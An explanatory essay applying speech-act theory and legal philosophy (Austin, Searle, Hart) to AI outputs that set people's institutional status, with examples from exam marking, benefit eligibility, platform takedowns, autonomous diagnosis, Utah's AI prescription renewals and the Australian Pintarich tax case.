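# AI outputs that change people's institutional status: grades, eligibility decisions, takedowns and diagnoses

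## What is the difference between informing someone and changing their status?

Schools, benefit offices, online platforms and hospitals use AI systems to state, for example, that an essay falls short of a pass, an applicant earns too much to qualify, a post breaks the rules or a scan shows a fracture. Many such statements only inform, and the reader may check or ignore them. Others settle a person's status with the institution, so that once they take effect, the student has failed and the applicant is ineligible. From the 1950s to the 1970s, philosophers of language and of law worked out this difference with human speakers in mind, taking many of their examples from courtrooms and ball games.

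Suppose a language model (an AI system that generates text) writes "This candidate has failed" in three settings. In the first, a private tutor's chatbot writes it to a pupil after reading her practice essay. She may disagree, ask the tutor or close the window, and nobody's record changes. In the second, an examiner uses a similar system to draft marks, and the sentence appears in a comment box beside a real script. It could affect the result, since a tired examiner may let it stand, but the candidate has neither passed nor failed until the examiner adopts it. In the third, an exam board connects the model to its results system, which publishes the sentence as the board's result. The candidate has now failed, so she cannot start the course that required a pass or truthfully write "passed" on a job application.

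The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* separates the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat, and the listener can't tell which from the sentence alone. "This candidate has failed" has one force in a tutor's chatbot and another in the results system, even if the same model produces both.

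An institutional status, such as "passed", "eligible" or "suspended", exists because an institution recognises it, and it carries rights, duties or exclusions. An AI output is status-changing when an institution treats it as settling someone's institutional status. It is informative when it settles nobody's status and its recipient may weigh, check or ignore it. An AI draft given to an examiner is informative as long as the examiner really can set it aside. Telling the two kinds apart therefore requires looking at what the institution does with the outputs, because reading them or inspecting the model is not enough.

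### Findings and exercises of power

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin argued against the old assumption that saying something always means stating something true or false. Saying certain words in the right circumstances can name a ship or bequeath a watch, rather than report that someone has done so. Austin first contrasted these "performative" utterances with statements, but gave up the clean division because stating is also something a speaker does. He instead sorted utterances roughly into five classes by their force, two of which bear directly on grades and eligibility decisions.

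In a verdictive, the speaker gives a finding, based on evidence or reasons, about a fact or value that is hard to be certain of. The model cases are the rulings of juries and umpires, and Austin's list of verdictive verbs includes "grade", "rank", "assess" and "diagnose" alongside "acquit" and "convict". In an exercitive, the speaker uses a power or right to decide that something is to be so, rather than judging that it is so. Dismissing, demoting, fining and appointing are exercitives. So are sentencing someone, as opposed to finding them guilty, and awarding damages, as opposed to assessing them. A benefits office does both within minutes when it finds that a claimant's income exceeds the limit, which is a verdictive, and stops the payment, which is an exercitive.

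Grading is therefore a verdictive, but a verdictive may be "official or unofficial", so the class includes both the chatbot's remark to the pupil and the board's published result. Austin saw the difference, but his classification has no separate category for it. A jury's finding makes someone a convicted felon, and an umpire who gives the batsman out makes the batsman out, although each finding is still supposed to be correct on the evidence.

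### Which way the words have to fit

The American philosopher John Searle revised Austin's scheme in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). "Illocutionary act" is Austin's term for what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or warning. Searle's main complaint was that the five classes followed no consistent principle. "Describe" appeared in two of them, and the exercitives included "appoint" alongside "advise" and "plead", even though appointing someone chairman makes them chairman rather than recommending that they become one.

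Searle lists twelve ways in which speech acts differ and builds mainly on three: the point of the act, the psychological state it expresses, and its direction of fit. An example borrowed from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates direction of fit. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he puts in the cart. At the door the two lists are identical. But suppose both lists have "bacon" and the man has actually picked up pork chops. The detective can correct his record by changing "bacon" to "pork chops". The shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list, because what he bought was supposed to match the list. Statements have the same direction of fit as the detective's list, words to world, while orders and promises have that of the shopper's list, world to words.

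Searle sorts speech acts into five classes, and an exam board might perform all of them in one letter. "Your script scored 38" is a representative, which commits the speaker to the truth of something. This is what "assertion" means here: a statement that is meant to fit the facts and that people judge true or false. "Return your candidate card" is a directive, which tries to get the hearer to act. "We will refund the fee" is a commissive, which binds the speaker to act. "We are sorry about the delay" is an expressive. The speaker takes the delay for granted and conveys a feeling about it, so the statement has no direction of fit.

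"Your registration is hereby cancelled" belongs to the fifth class, declarations. A declaration made with the right authority in the right institution makes its own content true, so a successful declaration always matches the world. "You're fired" and "I resign" are standard examples.

For this reason a declaration has both directions of fit. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", the world comes to match the words, as it does when someone obeys an order. But nobody has to do anything afterwards to make them match. The meeting is adjourned because the chair has represented it as adjourned. In a later paper, *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle insists that this is a single act with two directions, and that it would be a mistake to break it into a statement with an order attached.

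Changing someone's status by declaring it requires something outside language. Anyone who speaks English can state that it is raining, but a spectator who shouts "Out!" from the stands doesn't put a player out. Searle holds that, apart from a few special cases such as defining a word, a declaration needs an institution with its own rules, in which the speaker and hearer both have positions. Force can't replace such a position. An armed robber can give orders because he has a gun, but the gun doesn't give him an office. Likewise, an intruder who breaks into the results system can make "failed" appear beside a name, but can't fail anyone because they have no position on the exam board.

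The declaration creates a status that people collectively recognise. Searle's later work gives the general formula as "X counts as Y in context C", and each status brings what he calls deontic powers (rights, duties, permissions, requirements). The formula can be applied to its own results. A total of 38 counts as a fail in this exam, which may count as failing the year, which may in turn count as breaking the terms of a scholarship. A single mark can therefore change a person's standing in several ways, including some that the examiner never thought about.

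The declaration also doesn't need to be spoken or made in a ceremony. Most money, as Searle points out, exists physically only as magnetic traces on banks' computer disks, and when a bank changes a customer's record, it changes how much money the customer has. Similarly, the board fails someone by changing their entry in the results database from "pass" to "fail", provided that people recognise the database as the board's record.

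### Findings that count even when they are wrong

Exam results are not quite like declarations of war, because they can get an existing fact wrong. Before a board publishes a fail, the script and the marking scheme are already in the archive, and anyone can compare them to check whether the script meets the pass standard. A declaration of war has no such earlier fact to match, because the country is not in a declared war until the government declares it.

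Searle calls an act that both states a fact and changes a status a representative declaration. The umpire's "You are out" is a factual claim that the runner was tagged off base, and it can be wrong. It is also a declaration, because if the call survives any appeal, the runner is out for baseball purposes, whatever happened at the base. A judge's "guilty" works the same way for legal purposes. Searle writes a plain declaration as D ↕ ∅(p), where D is the declarational point, the double arrow is the two-way fit between words and world, the empty-set sign marks the absence of any expressed belief or wish, and p is the content. He writes a representative declaration as Dᵣ ↓↕ B(p). The added downward arrow means that the words must also fit facts that already existed, and B means that the speaker expresses a belief.

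Judges, jurors and umpires can lie when they give a decision, but nobody can lie in the act of declaring war. A judge who pronounces a defendant guilty while believing him innocent has lied, but the defendant is still legally guilty. Lying depends on what the speaker believes, and philosophers disagree about whether software believes anything, so the idea is hard to apply to a results system. It is easier to apply to the people around the system, such as an official who enters a mark that she knows to be wrong.

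According to Searle, institutions need findings that count even when they are mistaken because argument has to end somewhere. Only after the finding can the prisoner go free or to jail, the side retire, or the touchdown go on the board. A university that let applicants dispute every grade until both parties agreed would never fill a course. Finality is a real benefit, and anyone who objects to status-changing outputs as such has to explain how institutions would manage without it.

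The phrase "for baseball purposes" also shows that the act has a limited effect. A published fail does not make the candidate ignorant of chemistry. Diagnosis is an even clearer example, since no doctor's pronouncement gives anyone appendicitis. Searle therefore classes "diagnose" with the representative verbs, and notes that one can diagnose a person silently, without performing a speech act. A diagnosis changes someone's status only where an institution has attached a status to it, as when an insurer treats the entry in the medical record as settling who is covered.

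Representative declarations can look paradoxical. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on judicial decisions, discusses a puzzle from the legal theorist D. W. P. Ruiter. If a judge wrongly pronounces a man guilty, the declaration makes him guilty. The judge's assertion that he is guilty is then true, so it seems that no judge could ever convict wrongly. Ruiter responded by distinguishing an "institutional world", in which the man is guilty, from the surrounding world, in which he is not. The paper finds that distinction too vague and instead separates two discussions. In the dispute between the parties, the verdict is a declaration that closes the matter. In a further discussion, between the judge and anyone who doubts the verdict, it is a standpoint that the judge must defend with reasons, and a losing party can attack those reasons on appeal. If the verdict is false, that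 may be grounds for setting it aside, but it stands until someone does so.

"Guilty" can mean that someone committed the crime or that a court has convicted them. Similarly, "failed" can mean that an exam script fell below the standard or that the exam board has recorded the candidate as a fail. Publishing the result makes the candidate's fail official, but doesn't change whether the script met the standard.

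### Final is not the same as infallible

Someone might still say that the first meaning is useless. If the board's result is what counts, why insist that the script "really" passed? In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses the same thought about courts, expressed in the slogan that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

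In his reply, Hart imagines a game in which the players at first keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. After that, "the score is what the scorer says it is" in the sense that a player's own tally no longer affects the result. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A drunk or careless scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved, and that ruling is wrong even though it counts.

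Hart contrasts the ordinary game with "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer cannot make a mistake in that game, because there is no correct score apart from the scorer's choice. A player who says "That was a run" in the ordinary game is unofficially applying the same rule as the scorer, but in scorer's discretion the player can only be predicting what the scorer will do.

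An ordinary game can turn into one where the score is whatever the scorer says. A game is still cricket after a few plainly wrong rulings, and Hart grants that those rulings count as much as the right ones. But if wrong rulings become frequent, or the scorer rejects the scoring rule, then at some point either the players stop accepting the rulings or they are no longer playing cricket. An appeal body only partly solves this, because the person who decides the final appeal can also be wrong.

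An exam board that hands its marking to a model is a fairly clear example of this risk. As long as teachers, examiners and candidates can apply the marking scheme themselves and point to a script that the model marked wrongly, the results are final but can still be wrong. If the board stops comparing results with the scheme, and "pass" comes to mean whatever the model returns, the exam has become scorer's discretion, and candidates would do best to study the model.

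Some grades may have no single correct mark. In Hart's account, every rule has a core of settled meaning and an area of "open texture" where whoever applies it has to make a choice. A borderline history essay may fall in that area, but a total that leaves out the marks for question four is still an error.

### False, or unauthorised

Finality explains why an umpire's ruling counts even when it is wrong, but we need Austin's account of how performatives go wrong to explain why a spectator's shout doesn't count even when it is right. A performative requires an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, people and circumstances that are right for that procedure, and participants who carry it out correctly and completely. If any of these is missing, the act misfires, which means it is void. Austin imagines a man who smashes the bottle against a new ship and proclaims "I name this ship the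 *Mr. Stalin*", though no one chose him to name it. His act does not give the ship a name. An insincere promise, by contrast, abuses the procedure but is still a promise.

Austin calls a mistaken "out" a bad verdict. The umpire was sincere, and the call is not void, since the batsman has to go. So a status-changing output can fail in two ways. It can be false, because the facts and the rule do not support it, or it can lack authority or proper procedure, because the wrong source issued it or someone skipped a required step. Either failure can occur without the other, so there are four cases. In the examples below, the board's rules require a meeting to confirm results before the system publishes them.

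| | The finding is true | The finding is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority and procedure in order** | The board meets and publishes a fail for a script that is below the pass mark. The candidate has failed. | The board meets and publishes a fail, but the total leaves out a question and the script deserved a pass. The candidate has failed until someone with authority changes the result. |
| **Authority or procedure missing** | A test run of the system, before the meeting, sends "failed" to a candidate whose script is below the pass mark. The message is accurate and fails nobody. | The same test run sends "failed" to a candidate whose script deserved a pass. The message is wrong and fails nobody. |

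Evidence about whether an AI system's findings are accurate does little to show whether it has the authority to change someone's status, and vice versa. An exam board can learn how often a marking model's findings are false by comparing them with thousands of scripts that two examiners have marked. This comparison doesn't show whether the board's regulations allow the model to issue results. The board could vote to allow it, but the vote wouldn't change the model's error rate.

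The message in the bottom row can still do harm, even though it "fails nobody". An act that Austin calls "without effect" can have consequences. A bigamist's second marriage is void, but he has still committed bigamy. Similarly, a candidate who gets the test message may give up a university place that evening, and nothing in the message shows her that it is void. Habit can further blur the line between informing someone and changing their status. Searle observes that a group can make someone its boss without any rule, merely by refusing to decide anything until she arrives. In the same way, staff who always act on a system's output may turn it into the institution's decision, even though nobody agreed that it should be. Whether a machine can hold the authority needed to change someone's status is a separate question, and partly a legal one.

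Informing someone and changing their status also differ in how mistakes are corrected. If the tutor's chatbot misreads an essay, the tutor can correct it simply by saying so, much as the detective crosses out "bacon". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that speakers can generally take back what they have asserted, even though they cannot undo the past. A published result is harder to take back. Even if the candidate, her teacher and the examiner all agree that it is wrong, she has still failed until someone authorised under the board's procedure changes it.

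AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting AI systems to act as they should. An alignment requirement is a condition that an AI system, or the system together with the institution using it, must meet to act as it should. One possible requirement is "Do not state falsehoods", which would apply to the tutor's chatbot as much as to the exam board. Another is "Do not issue a result before the board has confirmed it", which would not apply to the chatbot because it issues no results. Classifying an output as status-changing does not establish whether it needs requirements of this second kind, or whether language models should avoid such outputs altogether.

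The term "automated decision" covers only decisions about a person that are reached by technical means without meaningful human involvement. It is hard to apply mainly because it is unclear how much involvement counts as meaningful. An examiner who reads the AI's draft, goes back to the script and then adopts the mark has made a human decision with a machine's help, whereas a board whose system publishes marks that nobody has looked at has made an automated one. It is less clear which kind of decision an examiner is making when they accept four hundred drafts in an hour.

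## How do grades, eligibility decisions, takedowns and diagnoses take effect?

Exam boards, benefits offices, online platforms and clinics all issue findings about people that can be false and still count. Published grades and benefit decisions are representative declarations, like an umpire's "out". Takedowns (a platform's removal or restriction of something a user has posted) fit that description only in part, since software can make a post disappear whether or not anyone recognises its authority. A diagnosis is an assertion, and it changes a person's status only when an employer, an insurer or a pharmacist acts on it.

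### How a score becomes a grade

An essay-scoring model estimates the score a trained human marker would give. Trained markers first apply the marking scheme to a sample of essays. A developer then fits the model to predict their scores from the text, and the testing company runs it on the remaining essays. The output for each essay is a number, say 5 out of 7, which is not yet a grade.

An exam board turns marks into a grade by adding them up and comparing the total with a grade boundary. In England, exam boards set the boundaries each year when marking is nearly complete, according to the exam regulator, Ofqual (2026). They set them higher for an easier paper and lower for a harder one. A grade therefore combines a finding with a decision. Anyone who has the script and the marking scheme can check whether the script earned 61 marks, but 61 marks amount to a grade 7 only because the board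 set the boundary at or below 61. The board then enters the grade in its results database and publishes it, and colleges and employers that require a 7 accept or reject the candidate accordingly.

A marking model supplies only the marks, so most of its mistakes are factual ones, where a script met the marking scheme better or worse than its mark indicates. Nobody could check grades against exam scripts in England in 2020, because the government had cancelled exams and an algorithm helped to set the grades.

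Education authorities differ on whether a model's mark can count without a person's approval, and in England, Ofqual does not allow it. Its rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", and Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* tells the awarding body's schools and colleges that software cannot fit that definition. In a January working paper, Ofqual (2026) repeated that using AI as the only means of determining a student's mark breaks its regulations. The rule also covers coursework and other non-exam assessment, according to slides that Ofqual (2026) prepared for exams officers. However, Ofqual (2024) had already classed computer marking against clearly set-out answer grids as a non-AI system, which suggests that the regulator objects to handing over judgement rather than to using machines.

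In New Jersey, a machine's score on a state test essay can take effect without a human also scoring it. Michael Yaple, a spokesperson for the state's education department, has said that machines alone scored about 90% of the essays on state tests and exit exams in one recent year, according to a newsletter from ClassCloud, an education technology vendor.

An AI scoring error reached Massachusetts school districts in the summer of 2025. The state uses AI to score essays in its annual tests, the MCAS, and about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (just under 0.2%) received wrong scores, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state's education department blamed a temporary technical issue and said it affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts would average nearly ten per district.

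A teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in mid-July. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, checked three of the essays. According to Boston.com, two scores were off by one and two points, and she raised the third from zero to six out of seven. For grades 3 to 5, the rubric in the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* gives up to four points for developing ideas and three for standard English. She then read nearly 1,000 essays and found that students had lost points for quoting the passage without quotation marks, according to ClassCloud. Cognia, the testing contractor, rescored the affected essays, and the matter was over by early August.

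Two careful markers can differ by a point, so the smaller discrepancies may come from what Hart called the open texture of a rule, but a gap of six points out of seven can't. These errors were still unlikely to change anyone's standing. The results were preliminary, because the department gives districts a period each year to report discrepancies, and the grade 10 test no longer counted towards graduation, as Particle.news' *Massachusetts MCAS 2025* notes.

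Minnesota had no such safeguard in 2000. Bowman (2000) reported in *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes* that a contractor's error, unrelated to AI, gave more than 47,000 students the wrong score on the state's maths test. Of these, 7,930 received a fail when they had passed, and 54 final-year students did not receive diplomas they had earned. The harm from scoring errors depends on the consequences the state attaches to a score, as well as on how often the errors occur.

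### How a file becomes "entitled" or "not entitled"

A benefits office usually applies conditions that legislators wrote before the claimant applied. A rule engine is software that stores such conditions explicitly and tests them against the entries in a claimant's file. Suppose a benefit is open to residents with savings under 6,000 and average monthly earnings under 1,600. The office's system takes the address from a public register, the savings from the claimant's form and the earnings from employers' tax reports. The engine writes "entitled" in the file if all three conditions hold. Otherwise it writes "not entitled", with a code for the condition that failed.

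The payments system reads that entry overnight. "Entitled" puts the claimant on the next payment run and may also qualify them for other help, such as free school meals. "Not entitled" closes the claim, stops any existing payment and starts the time limit for an appeal. None of this needs an official to open the file. If the office requires an official to confirm the entry first, the engine's output is only a draft, as an AI mark is in England.

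An engine can apply its conditions correctly and still give the wrong answer. For example, a claimant who earns 1,400 every four weeks has thirteen paydays a year, so her earnings average about 1,517 a month and she qualifies. But one calendar month contains two paydays, and her employer reports 2,800 for it. If the programmer wrote the condition as "earnings reported this month", the engine will return "not entitled", although every figure in the file is correct. Australia's Robodebt scheme made roughly the reverse mistake when it spread annual earnings evenly over fortnights in which people had earned very different amounts. Wrong data can also produce a wrong answer, as when the engine uses the tax record of someone else with the same name.

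Searle's category fits well here. Even a wrong entry stops the payment, and the office, like Hart's scorer, has a rule that it can misapply.

Statistical models fit less well, because they estimate something from patterns in past cases, such as the chance that a claimant has undeclared income, instead of testing a condition. The office then turns the estimate into a status by choosing a threshold. Suppose it stops payments at any score above 0.8, and a claimant scores 0.83. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, only 83 of every 100 people with that score have undeclared income. The score is accurate for the group, but an office that records it as a finding about each member knows that it will be wrong about the other 17, without knowing who they are.

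Some regulations define entitlement by a score, so that anyone with twelve points on the assessment form qualifies. The output can then be wrong in fewer ways. An answer on the form may be false or the points may be added up incorrectly, but a badly disabled applicant who really does score eleven can object only to the rule, not to how the office applied it. This moves the benefit some way towards Hart's "scorer's discretion".

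### What happens when a platform removes a post

On a large platform, a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) gives each new post or product listing a score for each rule, say 0.97 for "counterfeit goods". If a score is above a set threshold, enforcement software hides the item, adds a strike to the user's account and sends a notice. Less certain cases may go to human moderators. An automated finding and its penalty take effect together, often before anyone has seen the post, whereas a benefits office handles the determination and the payment run in separate systems.

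In a takedown, the declaration is what the platform records about the user: that she has broken the rules, has two strikes, or may no longer sell. These are institutional statuses, and an intruder in the moderation system can't confer them, just as an intruder in an exam board's database can't fail anyone. If the platform found out that an intruder had entered a strike, it could truthfully tell the user that she had never had one. Removing the post is not a declaration, because readers will be unable to see it whether the platform or an intruder removed it.

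The finding behind a takedown can also be false, though this is clearer under some rules than others. A handbag is counterfeit or not regardless of what the platform decides, but whether a joke is "harmful" under the platform's own terms depends a good deal on how the platform interprets them. Platforms accept that they get cases wrong, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in two years.

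Those reversals come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain each restriction to the affected user in a "statement of reasons" and to file a copy in a public database. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3,804,771,378 statements for the previous 180 days, from 367 active platforms, and classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That is about 21 million restrictions a day, roughly 9 million of them made without a human decision. Disabling access to content was the most common restriction, ahead of removal. The most common ground was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", a category in which platforms apply rules they wrote themselves.

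These totals are a poor guide to what happens to ordinary posts. Kieran Maynard, who publishes monthly summaries of the database, reports that a few marketplaces account for most of the volume, and that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. Someone whose holiday photo was removed therefore can't infer a 43% chance that no human looked at it. Maynard also explains that each record logs automated detection separately from automated decision, so the 43% excludes posts that software found and a moderator then removed. The automated share doesn't measure how carefully the moderator looked at those posts.

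### What a diagnosis changes

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. If a diagnosis of it turns out to be wrong, doctors say the patient never had the disease. But when an exam board corrects a candidate's fail, the candidate did have a fail on record until the correction.

Software has made this finding without a doctor since April 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the device reports whether she has more than mild retinopathy. The device is autonomous, meaning that no physician reviews the images at the point of care (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*). The result identifies patients who need a specialist and is not a final diagnosis. Unusually, the manufacturer rather than the clinician accepts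 contractual liability for it.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the study that led to the authorisation. Researchers enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics who had diabetes but no history of retinopathy. Certified photographers also took more detailed images and scans of the same eyes. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded these, and the researchers used its grades as the correct answers. The device caught 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity), above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. It could analyse the images of 96.1% of patients.

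About 24% of the patients had the condition. Among 1,000 such patients with usable images, those rates would give about 208 correct positives, 71 false alarms and 30 missed cases. Roughly a quarter of the people with a positive result would therefore not have the disease. The specialist who sees them next can find that out, but a patient with a false negative has no such appointment and may wait until her next screening. Diagnostic accuracy also doesn't establish whether patients keep more of their sight, and *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, notes that most of the evidence on such software measures accuracy rather than what happens to patients. Manufacturers also produce some of this evidence. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the maker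 of a newer device, AEYE-DS, tested it against expert readers in three studies with more than 1,200 patients.

The device's result changes the patient's status only slightly, by making her someone the clinic refers. Other diagnoses have larger effects. Suppose an employer grants paid sick leave only with a doctor's certificate. An employee who has flu but no certificate gets no paid leave, while a colleague gets it because his doctor mistook a cold for flu and certified him. A chatbot that correctly tells the first employee she has flu doesn't help her, because the payroll office doesn't accept a chatbot's diagnosis. Even if the doctor later finds that the colleague never had flu, the colleague was still on sick leave that week.

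The employer therefore makes the declaration, based on the diagnosis. An insurer can use the same diagnosis to cover a treatment or raise a premium, and a licensing authority can use it to revoke a driving licence. Each has its own rule about whose diagnosis counts. An insurer may also accept the diagnosis but refuse to cover the treatment, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has begun to use AI in reviewing some coverage requests. The same autonomous device, with unchanged software, could therefore affect a person's status a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how institutions use its diagnoses.

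### AI that renews prescriptions

A prescription is closer to a declaration than a diagnosis is. It rests on a medical judgement, but it also permits a pharmacist to dispense a drug that the patient could not otherwise buy. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. By October the state had four medical AI pilots, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

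A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle of her current medicine. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal straight to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The software can therefore grant a renewal on its own, but it isn't meant to refuse one on clinical grounds.

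The system's authority to renew prescriptions comes from a contract signed in October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It permits the company to use its AI to "authorize the renewal" of a prescription, and the state's licensing division promises not to take enforcement action over it. A physician named on the renewal gets the same protection if they do nothing beyond "being the named prescriber" and have no contact with the patient. The name on the prescription may therefore belong to someone who made no judgement about it. Utah has not given the software a licence, and the contract leaves federal law in force. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) points out that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions,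 though the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

So far, the AI's renewals have mostly been drafts. Under the agreement, a physician checks the first 250 before they go to the pharmacy. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to reach that number in each of nine drug classes before it could leave this first phase. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after the pharmacy has received them, and later only 5 to 10% each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a review of a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of every case.) Seven months into the pilot, the system was still in the first phase. When it moves to the second, pharmacists will be able to act on the same model's output before a doctor has checked it.

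TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months. The reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the rest. They also thought that 31% of the cases the system had passed to them did not need a physician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a physician's account of data that journalists obtained from the state, gives later figures. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September, and two physicians disagreed with it on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed.

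High agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter about the pilot that whether a drug is still right for a patient can depend on recent blood tests, new illnesses or how regularly she takes it. If her kidney function has declined and nobody has told the system, the AI and the physician can agree and both be wrong. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in a medical journal who found nothing in the public material to show that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes.

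The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responds in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that human prescribers also often approve renewals with limited individual review. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with a full consultation, but it leaves open how often either kind of renewal is wrong. The state's own Medical Licensing Board asked for the program's suspension in an April letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board's complaint concerned authority as well as accuracy, and good results in the pilot would address only accuracy.

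### How the four compare

One way to rank these outputs is by how much of the resulting status existed before the institution acted, from takedowns (the least) to diagnoses (the most). Before a takedown, there may be a breach, but there is no restriction or strike, and the platform often wrote the rule and interprets it as it likes. Grades come next, because the marks depend on the script but the board sets the grade boundaries. Eligibility decisions are third, because the law has usually already defined who qualifies, which leaves the office more to report and less to decide.

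The order holds only for typical cases. A takedown for counterfeit goods reports existing facts more than a takedown for breaching vague terms does, and a benefit that depends on a score from the office's own assessment form ranks beside or above grades. A prescription renewal sits near an eligibility decision because it gives new permission for a drug the patient already needed.

| Rank, from most to least constitutive | What the output brings about | What it reports and could get wrong | What turns it into a status |
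|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Takedown** | Almost everything: the restriction on the post and the strike on the account | Whether the post broke a rule, which may be vague and of the platform's own making | Enforcement software acts on a score, often with no human step |
| **2. Grade** | The official result, including where one grade ends and the next begins | Whether the script earned its marks under the marking scheme | The exam board sets boundaries and publishes the result |
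| **3. Eligibility decision** | The award or refusal of payment | Whether the claimant meets conditions that the law usually fixed in advance | The payments system reads the entry in the claimant's file, sometimes after an official confirms it |
| **4. Diagnosis** | Nothing about the disease, and by itself no sick leave or insurance cover | Whether the patient has the condition | A clinic, employer or insurer accepts the finding under its own rules |

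## When does a machine's output count as a decision?

A finding changes someone's status only if a person or body with authority issues it. When a computer produces the finding, it can be unclear who issued it, or whether anyone did. Courts and legislators have faced two forms of this problem. Sometimes an agency sends out what looks like a decision and later denies that anyone made one. At other times a company or an official describes a system's output as advice, although in practice it determined the outcome.

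### The tax office's letter to Mr Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian businessman, filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office billed him for $1,156,787.72, about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. The office can "remit" (cancel) some or all of the interest it charges, and Pintarich's accountant asked it to remit all of his. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could remit interest in a deputy commissioner's name.

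The two men spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich was to pay the tax in full while the office went on considering the interest. Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system, ordinary office software and not AI, generated a letter and sent it without his reading it. In the letter the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that was "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". This was almost $318,000 less than the November bill. The bank lent Pintarich the money on the basis of the letter, and he paid on the due date.

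The office kept charging interest. In February Celantano told the accountant that he was still reviewing the request. In May the office refused it and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days, and in August an official explained that the December letter had been "issued in error". After a further request, the office granted only a very small reduction in 2016. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office could use its power to remit the same interest only once, so if the December letter was a decision to remit, the less generous 2016 decision was invalid.

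In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would clear both the tax and the interest. He still lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to remit the interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel more than $75,000, and he thought he was only confirming a date for paying the tax. Since nobody had made up their mind to remit the interest, the office had not yet used its power and could still refuse.

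The majority took this test from a refugee case in which nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind. The member had signed a decision and handed it to the staff, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in more material. The judge had to determine whether the material came too late. He described deciding as reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then making it final by an overt act. Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that this description might not suit every legal issue, but saw no reason not to apply it to tax interest.

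They also accepted that the result might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters. But they thought the circumstances "quite unusual", and noted that an agency would normally need evidence to show that a letter did not match any conclusion its officials had reached.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practice and whether people outside it would regard the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was handling Pintarich's request, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a typing error and signs it without checking. Court orders are decisions even when they don't express what the judge intended, so courts have a procedure for correcting slips. Kerr thought that if officials could disown a letter by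 pointing to what had been in their minds, people could no longer rely on what agencies told them.

He also doubted that the problem would stay rare, because Australian departments were already using automated systems for bulk decisions, and humans became involved only when someone asked for a review. He thought the expectation that a decision follows from a human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past".

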